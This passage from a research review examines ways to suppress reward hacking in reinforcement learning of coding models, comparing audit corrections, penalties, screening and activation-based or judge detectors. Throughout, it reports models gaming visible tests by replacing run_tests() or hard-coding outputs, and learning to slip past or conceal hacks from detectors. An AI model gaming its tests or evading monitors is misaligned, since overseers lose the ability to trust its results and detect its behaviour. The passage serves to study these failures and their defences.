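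The other correction, which Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman proposed for coding agents, checks whole groups at random and adjusts the advantages directly. In a group of four hacks and four failures, each hack has an advantage of +0.94. A full check with the reflected penalty would make it −0.94, a change of −1.87. The correction divides this change by 0.28, so a hack gets about −5.75 if its group is checked and +0.94 if it isn't. The average is again −0.94, although no single update uses that value.

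The results below cover 1,000 unseen puzzles with eight responses each. Accuracy figures are percentage-point differences from the fewest-first model with the same seed.

| Passes checked | Late hack rate | Accuracy difference | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All passes | 0.1% in the first seed | +2.1, 0.0, −2.2 | 3 |
| Random passes, unbiased | below 1% | −6.1, −11.8, −7.3 | 3 |
| Random groups, unbiased | 0.35 to 2.19% | −8.0, −11.5, −10.0 | 3 |
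| Random groups, fewer passes more likely, unbiased | 0.27% | −1.2 | 1 |
| Random groups, plain reflected penalty | 50.1% | −5.3 | 1 |

Both corrections with uniformly random checks suppressed hacking almost as well as the fewest-first order, but their models solved far fewer puzzles, a loss that the hack rate alone would not reveal. In the second seed, the fewest-first model solved about 52% of the puzzles, while the model with unbiased checks of individual passes solved about 41%, a loss of more than a fifth of the correct answers. In the first seed, both corrections solved slightly fewer puzzles than the run with plain penalties in random groups, even though half of that run's responses were still hacks.

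### Why noise is the likely cause

Suppression alone can't explain the loss, because the fewest-first order and the full check removed hacking too. Li and colleagues argue that the correction's randomness caused the loss, and they ran two comparisons to test this.

The full check is the more important comparison because, on any given batch, it has the same average update as the group-level correction. The two differ only in how much individual updates vary around that average. If the average update were harmful, the fully checked models should also have lost accuracy. They stayed within about 2 points of the fewest-first models in all three seeds, so the average update can't account for a loss of 8 to 11.5 points. The fewest-first models achieved this with only 28% as many checks as the full design. Their correction is biased because it ignores many hacks in groups with many passes, but it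 never has to enlarge a penalty to compensate for those hacks.

Li and colleagues then reduced the variance of the advantages, while keeping the group-level correction unbiased, by giving groups with few passes a higher chance of a check. In the one run they tried, accuracy rose by 6.8 points (95% interval 5.4 to 8.1) and came within 1.2 points of the fewest-first model. They derived the probabilities from 1,000 groups in which they had already checked all 5,250 passes. The run's total of 1,498 checks doesn't include these, so a developer would need more checks to reproduce it.

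There is good evidence that noise does the damage, but it doesn't establish how. Changing the probabilities altered both the amount of randomness and which groups received checks. Equal average gradients also don't guarantee equal average changes to the model, because the optimiser rescales gradients and limits their size. A few very large corrections could therefore have a different effect from many moderate ones, even if their averages are equal. Li and colleagues say they have not identified which part of the randomness is harmful.

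Dividing by the standard deviation does not explain the fewest-first models' lead over the unbiased correction, although only one of the two designs in the comparison of individual checks included that step. Without it, the fewest-first models scored 2.2 and 2.0 points higher on unseen puzzles in the two seeds tested, which widened their lead to 14.0 and 9.4 points.

### Answers that hit the length limit

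The models with noisy corrections also reached the 2,048-token limit more often, which may be a simpler explanation for their low scores. With unbiased checks of individual passes, 3.3 to 13.9% of responses reached it, compared with 0.2 to 1.6% for the fewest-first models.

Counting only responses with a readable answer reduced the gap to between 4.5 and 5.9 points. This comparison isn't entirely fair, because the model that leaves hard puzzles unfinished is then scored on easier ones. Li and colleagues therefore let every cut-off response continue, up to 4,096 tokens. Only 9 of 1,779 became correct, and the gap was still 6.1 to 11.7 points.

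The accuracy loss under the group-level correction is harder to explain. In the first seed, 23.4% of its responses had no readable answer, but among readable answers it was 5.2 points more accurate than the fewest-first model. Continuing the cut-off responses made only 7 of 1,863 correct, so it still trailed by 7.9 points overall. In the other two seeds, few responses were unreadable, and the fewest-first model led by 10.0 to 10.9 points among readable answers. Truncation can't be the only cause, since the loss was just as large in seeds with almost none. In the first seed, however, the loss seems to have come largely from responses that never reached an answer and would not have done so with a longer limit.

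Measuring hacking and correctness during training can fail to reveal this kind of harm. Li and colleagues also trained one model only on the groups it had checked. It matched the fewest-first model on both measures during training, but 34.4% of its responses to unseen puzzles contained no answer, nearly all because they reached the token limit.

These comparisons show that two remedies with similar hack rates can differ greatly in accuracy, but they don't show how much accuracy is lost with the better one. The experiments have no baseline trained without the loophole, so even the fewest-first and fully checked models might have learned less than they would have with sound tests. The experiments cover only two models, of 3 and 4 billion parameters, and begin after hacking has emerged. Li and colleagues also treat the hidden tests as reliable. If those tests accepted some wrong programs, a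 penalty would push the model towards hacks they don't detect.

### Correcting the update instead of the reward

Moya and colleagues prove that a method relying only on the visible tests cannot guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct solutions. If the tests accept two kinds of response and only one is correct, the test results are the same whichever one it is, so the method makes the same update either way. An update that removes hacks in one case would therefore remove correct solutions in the other. That guarantee requires information beyond the visible tests, such as hidden tests or knowledge of what the task requires.

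Their method, projected audit correction, leaves the visible reward unchanged and adds a separate step to each update. It uses the checked responses to estimate h, the direction in the model's parameters that most quickly raises the hack rate, and all responses to estimate g, the direction that most quickly raises the visible pass rate. It then moves the model against

h − (g·h / ‖g‖²) g

The subtraction removes the part of h that would change the visible pass rate. Since visible passes are correct solutions plus hacks, a small step that lowers the hack rate while keeping the visible pass rate fixed must raise the true pass rate by the same amount. Moving against h without the subtraction could lower both the hack rate and the true pass rate, because hacks and correct solutions share much of their wording and code.

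The guarantee holds only for very small steps with accurate estimates. It also requires that the visible tests never reject a correct solution and that the correction be stronger than the ordinary reward's pressure towards hacks. Checking only some of the passes can be enough, but this makes the estimate of h noisier, and an individual step may fail to oppose hacking.

In the digit-replacement task, the method worked well even with few checks. Moya and colleagues reached a true pass rate of 95.2% when they checked a random quarter of the passes, against 97.2% when they checked them all. Checking a quarter took an average of 72 checks per run instead of about 293. Their correction, like those that lost accuracy in Countdown-Code, gives each caught hack more weight when there are fewer checks. But it also rescales the combined correction to a set length, so a large weight can't produce a correspondingly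 large step. This may have limited the effect of noise, although the task is also so simple that nearly every corrected run finished close to a perfect score.

The projection helped the model learn sooner but did not improve its final accuracy, a smaller benefit than the theory might suggest. With full checking, the true pass rate after five of the 20 rounds was 85.0% with the projection and 65.6% without it. By the end, the simpler correction without the projection was at least as accurate at every level of checking, and it reached 96.1% at the lowest level.

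The method did not transfer easily to Countdown-Code. Li and colleagues first applied the original rule while training all the model's parameters, and the model collapsed within one step. They then adapted the projection to the optimiser. In the one run they report, late hacking was 64.8%, compared with 15.2% without the projection, and 18.1% of responses were correct, compared with 26.5%. They point out that the visible reward continues to reinforce hacks at every step, and that the projected correction, by design, can't oppose the direction in which that reward pushes the model. These results don't test the original method under its own conditions, because Moya and colleagues updated only a small set of added parameters and their guarantees don't cover the adapted version.

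## How much does an imperfect detector cost in correct solutions?

When a detector misses a hack, the hack keeps its full reward, which weakens the suppression of hacking. A detector can also flag honest responses, and these false alarms interfere with learning to program even before there is any hacking to suppress. Qwen3-4B almost never hacks at the start of LeetCode training and solves about 20% of the training problems. If a detector flags 5% of honest responses, about 13 of the 256 responses in each early step are false alarms, and two or three of those are correct solutions.

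### What a false alarm does to a group

Suppose a group of 16 contains four correct solutions and 12 failures, and the detector wrongly flags one of the correct solutions. Under the reflected penalty, that solution gets a reward of −2.5 instead of 3.5. The other three correct solutions get 3.5 each and the failures get 0.5 each, so the mean reward is 0.875 and the sample standard deviation is 1.5. The flagged solution's advantage is therefore (−2.5 − 0.875) / 1.5 = −2.25, while each failure's is −0.25, so the update discourages the flagged solution nine times as strongly as it discourages each failure.

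The table compares this with two milder treatments of the same false alarm.

| Treatment of the flagged solution | Flagged solution | Each other correct solution | Each failure | Sum over correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No false alarm | +1.68 | +1.68 | −0.56 | 6.71 |
| Screening | 0 | +1.93 | −0.48 | 5.80 |
| Penalty of 3.0 (reward 0.5) | −0.47 | +2.02 | −0.47 | 5.58 |
| Reflected penalty (reward −2.5) | −2.25 | +1.75 | −0.25 | 3.00 |

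Correct solutions to the same problem tend to share code, so the sum in the last column roughly indicates how strongly the group reinforces solving the problem. A single false alarm cuts that sum by more than half under the reflected penalty, but by only about a sixth under the other two treatments.

Wong and colleagues subtract a penalty of 3.0, equal to the reward for passing, from any flagged response, whether or not it passed. A flagged failure therefore drops from 0.5 to −2.5. If a group has one correct solution and 15 failures, a false alarm on one of the failures also lowers the correct solution's advantage, from 3.75 to 2.74.

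Screening excludes flagged rollouts from the group's mean and standard deviation and from the reward part of the update. A false alarm then wastes a correct solution but doesn't discourage it. However, each flag shrinks the batch, so any hacks the detector misses make up a larger share of what remains. In one run, screening removed more than half of all responses, and the missed hacks then dominated the updates.

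A small number of random false alarms does little harm. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports an experiment, unrelated to hacking, in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained with GRPO while the checker randomly rejected some correct answers. The model's average score on six benchmarks fell from 48.4 to 48.2 at a 5% error rate and to 47.8 at 10%. Randomly accepting wrong answers at the same rates lowered the score more, to 47.6 and 46.8.

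Real detectors rarely err at random. A detector that mistakes a legitimate programming style for a hack will flag it across many groups, and the model will learn to avoid that style. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes the equivalent problem in mathematics, where rigid answer-matching rules reject valid answers, depriving the model of a learning signal.

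### Perfect labels and degraded ones

Wong, Engels and Nanda first compared penalties with screening in a preliminary benchmark in December 2025. They trained Qwen3-4B for 200 steps with three seeds per condition and measured performance with the loophole closed. They used five detectors:

- perfect labels, which identify every hack by running the real tests
- the same labels with 10% flipped at random
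- the same labels with 30% flipped at random
- a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations
- a language-model judge, Claude Haiku 4.5

With perfect labels, the penalty kept hacking at about 0% and screening kept it at 0.9%. Both groups of models also solved significantly more problems than the no-loophole baseline (p < 0.01), so suppressing hacks with a perfect detector didn't have to reduce capability, at least over 200 steps.

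The gain over the baseline surprised the researchers, who suggested two explanations but tested neither. The baseline models might also do something like hacking, such as defining their own evaluation functions, which would be hard to find because they could have any name. Or hacking might go together with poor reasoning, so that discouraging hacking also improves reasoning.

Neither explains the penalty result very well, because a penalty of 3.0 with perfect labels gives almost exactly the same rewards as an environment without the loophole. In both, a hack earns 0.5 and a correct solution earns 3.5. One remaining difference that might explain the result is the prompt, which mentions the evaluation function only when the loophole is open. The result could also be due to chance. The significance test compared scores problem by problem after averaging over the three seeds, so it doesn't measure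 how much the result might change with three new training runs.

The same reward for caught hacks worked less well in Li and colleagues' experiments, but they started with a model that already hacked in a quarter of its responses. It is probably easier to keep a rare hack from spreading than to remove a common one.

Models trained with less accurate detectors performed worse. Across 15 runs with each method, the correlation between a detector's accuracy during training and the model's final performance was 0.83 for screening and 0.75 for penalties. At equal detector accuracy, models trained with screening solved about 2.3 percentage points more problems than models trained with penalties (95% interval 0.3 to 4.3). This is consistent with the effect of false alarms, since screening never trains the model away from a correct solution, even when the detector wrongly flags it.

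Screening also seemed to give less protection against hacking, which exceeded 20% in four of the 15 screening runs but only one of the 15 penalty runs. A split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time even if both methods were equally prone to fail, so the difference in protection is much less certain than the difference in performance.

Overall accuracy also doesn't show which errors a detector makes. The Haiku judge caught roughly 85 to 95% of hacks, but only about half of its labels during training were right. It still held hacking back when used as a penalty, but two of three runs hacked when it was used for screening. Both uses led to many fewer correct solutions than perfect labels or the probe did. The probe was about 80% accurate during training, and the three runs that used it as a penalty had no hacking at the end. The three runs with labels randomly degraded to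 90% accuracy averaged 15% hacking, because one of them started hacking.

### Random errors and learnable ones

In the November 2026 experiments, Wong and colleagues doubled training to 400 steps and used ten seeds per condition. They again degraded perfect labels at random, this time to 90%, 70% and 50% accuracy, and compared these labels with two detectors that a developer could build without knowing the loophole. One was a probe trained on examples of deception and flattery from unrelated tasks. The other was a judge, Qwen3 235B, whose instructions described reward hacking in general but not this hack.

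Labels with random errors, at 70% and 90% accuracy, suppressed hacks and preserved performance as well as or better than real detectors of equal or higher accuracy. Before training, the judge classified 86% of sample responses correctly, yet most of the runs that used it as a penalty still ended in hacking. Random errors contain no pattern for a model to learn, but a real detector tends to miss the same kinds of hack each time, and those hacks keep their full reward.

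A detector can be exploited like other checks. GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including its errors (*Checking the Checkers*, 2026), so models can learn to produce hacks that the detector misses. An early paper on this risk, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025), found that penalising hacks detected in a model's written reasoning could fail to stop the hacking and instead lead the model to conceal it.

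When this happens, the hack rate rises and the true pass rate falls, because missed hacks receive full reward and displace correct solutions. False alarms can still penalise honest responses, and the detector may flag fewer hacks.

### When does hacking stop paying?

Wong and colleagues explain the results of the random detectors by comparing the average reward for hacking with the average reward for an honest attempt. With a detector that is right 90% of the time, a hack earns 0.5 when caught and 3.5 when missed:

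0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

An honest attempt earns 0.5 for compiling and another 3.0 if it is correct. The models solve about 35% of the problems at the point where hacking takes off. If the detector also penalises a tenth of honest attempts, the average is

0.5 + 0.35 × 3.0 − 0.1 × 3.0 = 1.25

Honest attempts therefore earn more reward on average. The average of 1.25 assumes that the detector falsely flags a tenth of all honest attempts, including incorrect ones. If it falsely flagged only correct attempts, the average would be about 1.45.

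The same calculation gives the accuracy at which the two strategies pay equally. Let a be the probability that the detector labels any response correctly, whether it is a hack or not. A hack then earns 3.5 − 3a on average, and an honest attempt earns 1.55 − 3(1 − a). Setting them equal gives

3.5 − 3a = 3a − 1.45

and so a = 4.95 / 6 = 0.825. Under these assumptions, hacking pays better if the detector is less than 82.5% accurate, and honest attempts pay better if it is more accurate than that.

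For a solve rate p, the break-even accuracy is 1 − p/2. The easier the problems, the less accurate the detector needs to be.

| Solve rate | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10% | 95% |
| 20% | 90% |
| 35% | 82.5% |
| 50% | 75% |

GRPO compares responses to the same problem, so the solve rate on each problem matters, not only the average. A detector with 90% accuracy clears the threshold for an average solve rate of 35%, but on a problem that the model solves only 10% of the time, a hack still earns more reward than an honest attempt. If the hack works on every problem, as replacing run_tests() does, what the model learns on hard problems can carry over to easier ones. At a solve rate of 20%, the average for the training problems before training, a hack and an honest attempt earn the same reward under a 90% accurate detector. This may partly explain why the model learned to hack in one of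 the three December runs with such a detector.

Most real detectors don't make both kinds of error equally often. In the general case, honest attempts pay better if

penalty × (share of hacks caught − share of honest responses flagged) > 3 × (1 − solve rate)

With a penalty of 3.0 and a solve rate of 35%, the detector must catch a share of hacks at least 65 percentage points higher than the share of honest responses it flags. Wong and colleagues measured both shares on responses to LeetCode problems kept out of the main training set.

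| Detector | Hacks caught | Honest responses flagged | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (judge) | 87.1% | 4.7% | 82 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (judge) | 84.2% | 11.1% | 73 |
| Qwen3 235B (judge) | 67.3% | 3.5% | 64 |
| GLM 5.1 (judge) | 67.0% | 4.2% | 63 |
| Probe, sensitive threshold | 88% | 39.7% | 48 |
| Probe, standard threshold | 51% | 9.6% | 41 |
| Probe, strict threshold | 13% | 0.8% | 12 |

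Only two of the judges score above 65 points. The probe's standard threshold was meant to flag 5% of honest responses. It did so on the data used to set it, but flagged almost 10% on LeetCode. The sensitive threshold was meant to flag 10% and flagged about 40%. A false-alarm rate measured on one kind of data can therefore greatly understate the harm on another.

This calculation uses a fixed detection rate. If a model learns to produce hacks that the detector misses, hacking can become more rewarding than honest attempts during training. In the example, honest attempts receive an average reward of 1.25. Hacks average 1.1 when the detector catches 80% of them, but 2.3 if it later catches only 40%.

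### Equal accuracy before training, unequal results after it

The two judges with almost identical scores in the table had very different effects on training. With GLM 5.1 as judge, the trained models solved 19.4% of the test problems when the loophole was closed. With Qwen3 235B, they solved 12.7%, about a third fewer and barely more than the roughly 12% that the model solved before training. Qwen3 235B's accuracy and false-alarm rate before training did not predict this shortfall.

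More capable judges generally lost less accuracy during training, and the models trained with them hacked less. Wong and colleagues caution that they need to test more judges to be confident of this pattern. Letting a judge reason before it answered improved the results with Qwen3 235B but worsened them with GLM 5.1.

Checking the results with a different judge may not reveal the problem. In the first three runs with Qwen3 235B as the judge, its accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of the other three judges, which weren't used in those runs, fell by 30 to 34% on the same models. The judges apparently share some weaknesses, so hacks that one misses are likely to be missed by the others too. Hidden tests don't have this problem, at least for hacks that they can expose.

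A developer can also revise the detector as the model changes. In *The Verification Horizon*, the researchers periodically examined new responses, added recurring kinds of cheating to the detector's list, and counted passing solutions as failures if the detector flagged them. On variants of SWE-bench, this reduced hacking and increased the number of tasks the agent solved without cheating. But the comparison was with a run that had no mitigation, so it doesn't show whether false alarms lowered performance below what training without loopholes would have achieved.

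### Stronger penalties and collapsed runs

By the inequality above, a developer with a mediocre detector could simply raise the penalty. Doubling it to 6.0 halves the required difference from 65 to 32.5 points, which even the probe with the standard threshold would meet. After the failed December run, the researchers made a similar proposal. Raising the penalty to 4.0 would give hacks an average of

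0.9 × (−0.5) + 0.1 × 3.5 = −0.1

which is below the 0.5 that an ordinary failure earns. They warned that it would also discourage wrongly flagged solutions more strongly.

In the November experiments, Wong and colleagues varied how much influence the detector had. They set the penalty to half the reward for passing, equal to it, or double it, and they made the thresholds stricter or more sensitive. They also compared a fixed penalty for flagged responses with a progressive one, which grows with the detector's score and so affects nearly every response. To put these variations on one scale, they divided the average size of the penalty in the first 20 steps by the rest of the reward.

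Runs with a higher ratio hacked less (r = −0.65). Small or rare penalties didn't reduce hacking, and the models learned the hack without having to evade the detector. One reason is that a caught hack still gets a reward of 2.0 under a half-size penalty. In a group of only caught hacks and ordinary failures, that penalty doesn't lower the hack's advantage.

The strongest setting, a progressive penalty at double weight, caused a different failure. In 40% of runs, the models collapsed into giving only wrong answers. Typically, the detector's penalties pushed most rewards in a group below zero. A few responses that didn't attempt the problem drew little or no penalty, so they received higher rewards than honest but unsuccessful attempts, and training reinforced them until they dominated.

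An invented example shows how this can happen even though correct solutions still earn the most. Suppose the detector gives honest attempts a score of 0.3 out of 1 and a trivial program that does nothing useful a score of 0.03. With a progressive penalty of 6.0 times the score, the trivial program earns 0.5 − 0.18 = 0.32. A correct solution earns 3.5 − 1.8 = 1.7, but an honest failure earns 0.5 − 1.8 = −1.3. If the model solves 20% of the problems, an honest attempt earns on average

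0.2 × 1.7 + 0.8 × (−1.3) = −0.7

The trivial program earns more reward unless the model solves more than 54% of the problems. In a group without any correct solution, the comparison favors the trivial program even more, because almost all differences in reward come from the detector's scores.

Collapse was rare, occurring in 12 of 670 training runs, all in the coding environment. Two of the 12 occurred when the researchers gave partial credit for each test passed, one of them in an environment without a loophole, so a detector isn't the only possible cause. A collapsed model has a hack rate of zero, so Wong and colleagues count these runs as hacked to avoid mistaking them for successes.

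A sensitive detector can also become less effective without any visible damage. In one run with the probe's sensitive threshold, the model never started hacking, so every flag was a false alarm. The probe flagged about 60% of responses at the start and almost none by step 400. The model had adapted to avoid the penalties, which also made it harder to monitor. The probe detected 89% of a fixed set of hacks before the run, but only 48% after it. If the model had started hacking later, the probe would probably have missed much of it.

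### Why the later verdict is less favourable

Wong and colleagues concluded in November that no method fully removed hacking without affecting performance. This seems to contradict both the December result and a conference paper on an earlier stage of the work. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, the conference paper, reports that the best methods performed comparably to the no-loophole baseline without significantly more hacking.

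Much of the difference comes from the detectors. The clearest December success relied on perfect labels, which developers rarely have. The December probe had the advantage of training on hacks from the same kind of environment, whereas the standard November probe was trained only on unrelated tasks. A November probe trained on hacks from earlier runs in the coding environment also suppressed hacking. Together, the results show that a penalty can work with a detector that already recognises the hack, but that suppressing hacking is much harder without one.

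Longer training also showed that screening can fail even with perfect labels. In four of ten 400-step runs with perfect screening, the model learned to hack, although no hack contributed to the reward part of an update. Screening removed only the hacks, so correct solutions that also replaced run_tests() stayed in and reinforced the replacement. On problems the model couldn't solve, the same replacement produced hacks, which screening removed without penalizing. In December, attempts to replace the function had already grown during screening while hacks stayed near 1%.

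Three seeds were also too few to rule out frequent failure. With three successes out of three, the true failure rate could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. Ten successes out of ten would lower that limit to 26%.

Better detectors narrowed the gap in two other environments, neither involving programming. In one, a model answering medical questions earns partial reward for agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion. When Wong and colleagues used a more sensitive threshold and easier questions, a judge reduced hacking to the level of the no-loophole baseline. Performance didn't fall compared with the unmitigated run, but that is a weaker standard than matching the no-loophole baseline.

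The other environment rewards detailed biographies, which encourages models to invent facts. The improved judge cut hacking there by 86 percentage points. Wong and colleagues report in their conference abstract that hacking fell from 70–100% to 0% across these two environments, but in the November version they claim that only some of the methods returned it to its level before training. The loss in accuracy is easier to see in the biographies. Reference articles supported 49% of the claims made by models trained without the loophole, 32% for models trained with the improved judge, and 11% for unmitigated models. The judge therefore recovered a little over half of the accuracy lost to the loophole.

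## Can penalties based on the model's activations spare honest solutions?

At each layer, a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it uses to compute the next token. A detector can score a response from its activations, without hidden tests or a second model. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes two common methods. One is to train a probe on the activations of labelled examples. The other is to take the average activations of examples with some property, subtract the average for examples without it, and measure how far a new response lies along the resulting direction.

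Training can then subtract the score from the reward. If the update uses the score only as a number, it changes which responses the model writes. If it also backpropagates through the score, it can lower the score of an unchanged response by altering the activations behind it. Fel and colleagues found that backpropagating through the score badly degraded the original detector, even when it suppressed hacking. The two systems compared here use the score only as a number. This method can also fail, since most of the runs that Wong and colleagues penalised with a probe in this way still ended in hacking.

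### A detector trained on attempts

The detector in HACKTRACE was trained on about 133,000 attempts by Qwen3-8B, including 26,329 shortcuts. The training label marks every attempted shortcut, whether or not it succeeds. For example, a response that deletes one failing test but still fails another counts as a shortcut, even though it earns no reward.

Jiang and colleagues compared detectors trained on attempted exploits with detectors trained only on successful ones. They measured how often a detector scored a shortcut above an honest response to the same problem, where 50% is chance. With editable tests, activation-based detectors trained on attempts ranked 96 to nearly 100% of these pairs correctly. Those trained only on successes ranked 13 to 65% correctly, partly because their training data included failed shortcuts as examples of honest work.

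The detector reads the activations at two of the model's 36 layers while the model writes its final answer. It scores each token and averages the eight highest scores. The first reinforcement-learning runs used an earlier version, which instead learned how much weight to give each token.

Its main competitor is a self-report probe, an approach that Taufeeque and colleagues developed. The probe shows the model the finished files, appends the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and the fixed answer "Yes", and reads the activations at the last token. The extra pass through the model adds only about 0.7 seconds to a training step of roughly 107 seconds.

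### Strong and weak penalties

For the reinforcement-learning runs, Jiang and colleagues made the test file read-only. The model could still hard-code the expected outputs, and they told it in the prompt that doing so counted as success. Removing this permission and the phrase "by any means necessary" lowered the share of responses that took a shortcut in this setting from 22% to 0.9%.

The reward was R − λψ, where R is 1 if the visible tests pass and 0 otherwise, ψ is the detector's score between 0 and 1, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training lasted 120 steps, each with eight responses to one problem. Every 20 steps, the model attempted 60 unseen problems. Some runs used only problems with correct visible tests, while mixed runs added versions with a deliberately wrong expected output. The hack shares below are based on GPT-5.4's labels rather than the hidden tests.

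| λ | Training problems | Hack share of passes, HACKTRACE | Hack share of passes, self-report | Honest passes per 100 attempts, HACKTRACE | Honest passes per 100 attempts, self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | correct | 85.1% | 85.1% | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| 0 (no penalty) | mixed | 81.6% | 81.6% | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| 0.5 | mixed | 81.3% | 52.5% | 9.5 | 17.3 |
| 1 | mixed | 29.8% | 38.8% | 23.1 | 20.7 |
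| 2 | correct | 2.4% | 15.5% | 28.7 | 29.2 |
| 10 | correct | 4.7% | 3.8% | 28.7 | 26.7 |
| 10 | mixed | 2.7% | 4.4% | 27.4 | 28.5 |

Strong HACKTRACE penalties cut the share of passing responses that were hacks from 82–91% to 1–5% across all settings, including one with a much weaker KL term. Honest responses that also passed the hidden tests rose from 3–6% of attempts to 16–17%, and the self-report penalty gave almost the same result. The newer version of the detector did slightly better than the one in the table, reducing the hack share to 1.5% at λ = 10 on correct problems.

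Some of these figures are unstable. A second table in the same paper lists the hack share without a penalty as 93.4% on correct problems. For the self-report penalty at λ = 2, it lists 2.8% from four seeds instead of 15.5% from eight.

Weak penalties fail because a passing shortcut still earns more reward than a failed response. At λ = 1, HACKTRACE gave passing shortcuts an average score of 0.89 and failed responses 0.05, so a shortcut earned 1 − 0.89 = 0.11 and a failure earned −0.05. If the scores stayed the same, failures would earn more than shortcuts once λ exceeded about 1.2. For the self-report probe, which gave shortcuts 0.67 and failures 0.13, the threshold would be about 1.9. The average scores don't explain why HACKTRACE did worse than the self-report probe at λ = 0.5, because HACKTRACE penalized shortcuts more there too.

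A weak penalty may also just take longer to work. When Jiang and colleagues continued some of the runs at λ = 1, the HACKTRACE models had stopped cheating by steps 260 to 360, while half of the passes under the self-report penalty were still shortcuts. In the runs they continued to step 240 at λ = 0.5, the HACKTRACE models cheated in about 95% of their passes.

### When no honest solution can pass

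The contradictory problems added in the mixed runs make hacking harder to suppress, because an honest response to them can't earn the reward for passing. On an ordinary problem, a correct solution earns about 1 and can raise the group's mean above what a penalised shortcut earns. On a contradictory problem at λ = 0.5, the penalised shortcut earns 0.56 and every honest response earns about −0.08, so training reinforces the shortcut even though the detector flags it.

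This makes the penalty strengths harder to compare, because Jiang and colleagues tested the two weak penalties only in mixed runs and λ = 2 only in runs with correct tests. The required strength might be lower if all tests were correct. They tried λ = 10 in both settings, and at that strength the contradictory problems made little difference to hacking or honest passes on the unseen problems, whose tests were all correct.

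A strong penalty can remove the incentive to cheat on a contradictory problem, but it can't teach the model to solve it. Once every response fails, rewards differ only because of the detector's scores, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies even tiny differences. An earlier pilot with editable tests, which used only contradictory problems for training, was uninformative for a related reason. There, 98.8% of responses failed the visible tests, and the differences between penalties were no larger than those between seeds.

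### What a low hack share leaves out

The hack share excludes failed attempts, so it doesn't show how few responses pass. Without a penalty, roughly 56 of 100 attempts on correct problems passed, about 47 of them by cheating. With the HACKTRACE penalty at λ = 10, about 30 passed, one or two of them by cheating. Under either penalty, 66 to 72% of attempts failed the visible tests. The penalty thus turned most of the hacks into failures, but honest passes also rose by about 20 per 100 attempts.

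Even when the hack share is low, many of the remaining passes fail the hidden tests. Between 9 and 12 of every 100 attempts passed the visible tests in a way the judge considered honest but failed the hidden ones. If every visible pass that failed the hidden tests counted as a hack, the hack share would be about two-fifths instead of 1 to 5%. Many of these programs probably contain honest mistakes or run too slowly. The penalty isn't meant to remove them, but they still receive the full reward.

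*HACKTRACE* does not include a baseline run without the loophole, such as one rewarded on the hidden tests, which would have shown how much Qwen3-8B can learn from these problems. The closest reference is the data collected before reinforcement learning, in which 24.3% of attempts with read-only tests passed honestly. The 27 to 32% reached with strong penalties is only a little higher, although the earlier attempts covered problems of more varied difficulty. Most of the apparent gain could therefore come from preventing the collapse seen in the unmitigated runs.

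GPT-5.4 also supplied most of the labels for training the detector, so evaluation could miss the same shortcuts as training. Two checks reduce this concern but don't remove it. A human annotator agreed with 97% of the labels on 305 attempts from the original data. In a separate check of reinforcement-learning responses, the judge marked 7 of 79 wrong programs as special-casing, which a simple execution rule had missed.

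Results also varied widely between seeds, which the averages don't show. Jiang and colleagues list ten pairs of runs on correct problems with λ = 10. After 120 steps, honest passes ranged from 0 to 40% under each penalty. In one HACKTRACE run, no response to the unseen problems contained a solution, although the model later recovered to 20% honest passes. On average, 26% of responses under HACKTRACE and 41% under the self-report penalty contained no solution, compared with 0% in the unmitigated runs.

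At step 360, none of the ten self-report models cheated on the unseen problems, but only 2% of their attempts passed honestly and 90% contained no solution. Seven of the ten models passed nothing. The corresponding HACKTRACE models passed honestly in 22% of attempts.

### The penalty that honest solutions pay

The self-report runs probably collapsed because honest solutions also received part of the penalty. The figures below are averages over honest passing responses in steps 61 to 120. Passing the visible tests earns 1 point.

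| Setting | Penalty, HACKTRACE | Penalty, self-report | Score of at least 0.5, HACKTRACE | Score of at least 0.5, self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, λ = 2 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.2% | 5.6% |
| Correct, λ = 10 | 0.05 | 1.99 | 0.1% | 2.9% |
| Mixed, λ = 10 | 0.07 | 0.83 | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| Correct, λ = 10, weak KL term | 0.08 | 0.98 | 0.2% | 2.8% |

On correct problems at λ = 10, an average honest solution lost twice as much reward to the self-report penalty as it gained by passing, because its score of about 0.2 was multiplied by 10. Counting false alarms would hardly have revealed this, since only 2.9% of these solutions scored 0.5 or more. HACKTRACE wasn't always better. In the first 20 steps of the mixed runs, it gave 2.6% of honest solutions a score of at least 0.5, compared with 0.2% for the self-report probe.

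Penalizing honest solutions did no visible damage in the first 120 steps, when training with either penalty produced about the same number of correct solutions. To test whether penalizing low scores caused the later collapse, Jiang and colleagues penalized only the part of the self-report score above 0.5. Honest passes in steps 260 to 360 were 17.1% with this change, compared with 6.2% without it, though 5.2% of passes were shortcuts.

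Better labels helped even more. The first runs used labels from a screen in which GPT-5.4 had judged only responses that passed the visible tests or changed them. With a read-only test file, failed shortcuts therefore counted as honest, which partly broke the principle of labelling attempts. After Jiang and colleagues completed the labels and refitted the self-report probe, honest passes stayed at 26.2% in steps 260 to 360. The newer HACKTRACE detector, trained on the same labels, kept 19.9%, but the difference could be due to chance. The honesty question therefore doesn't make the collapse inevitable.

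Even under HACKTRACE, honest passes declined over time. With the newer detector, they fell from 30.8% in the first 120 steps to 24.5% in steps 140 to 240, and then to the 19.9% above. Little hacking remained to explain this decline, and without a comparison run without the loophole, it's unclear whether the penalty or the long training caused it.

Activations weren't essential for suppressing hacking here. A detector based on 22 simple features of the final code and tests, such as how many expected outputs appear in the program, kept honest passes at 33.3% in steps 140 to 240, with a hack share of 1.2%. A text detector based on word frequencies failed. By step 240, the model had learned to write shortcuts largely without comments, and 46% of its passing training responses cheated. The HACKTRACE detector, which wasn't used in this run, still flagged 96% of the run's shortcuts. Activations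 may therefore help when the wording changes, but a text detector that uses the right features can do as well.

### A direction from pairs of sentences

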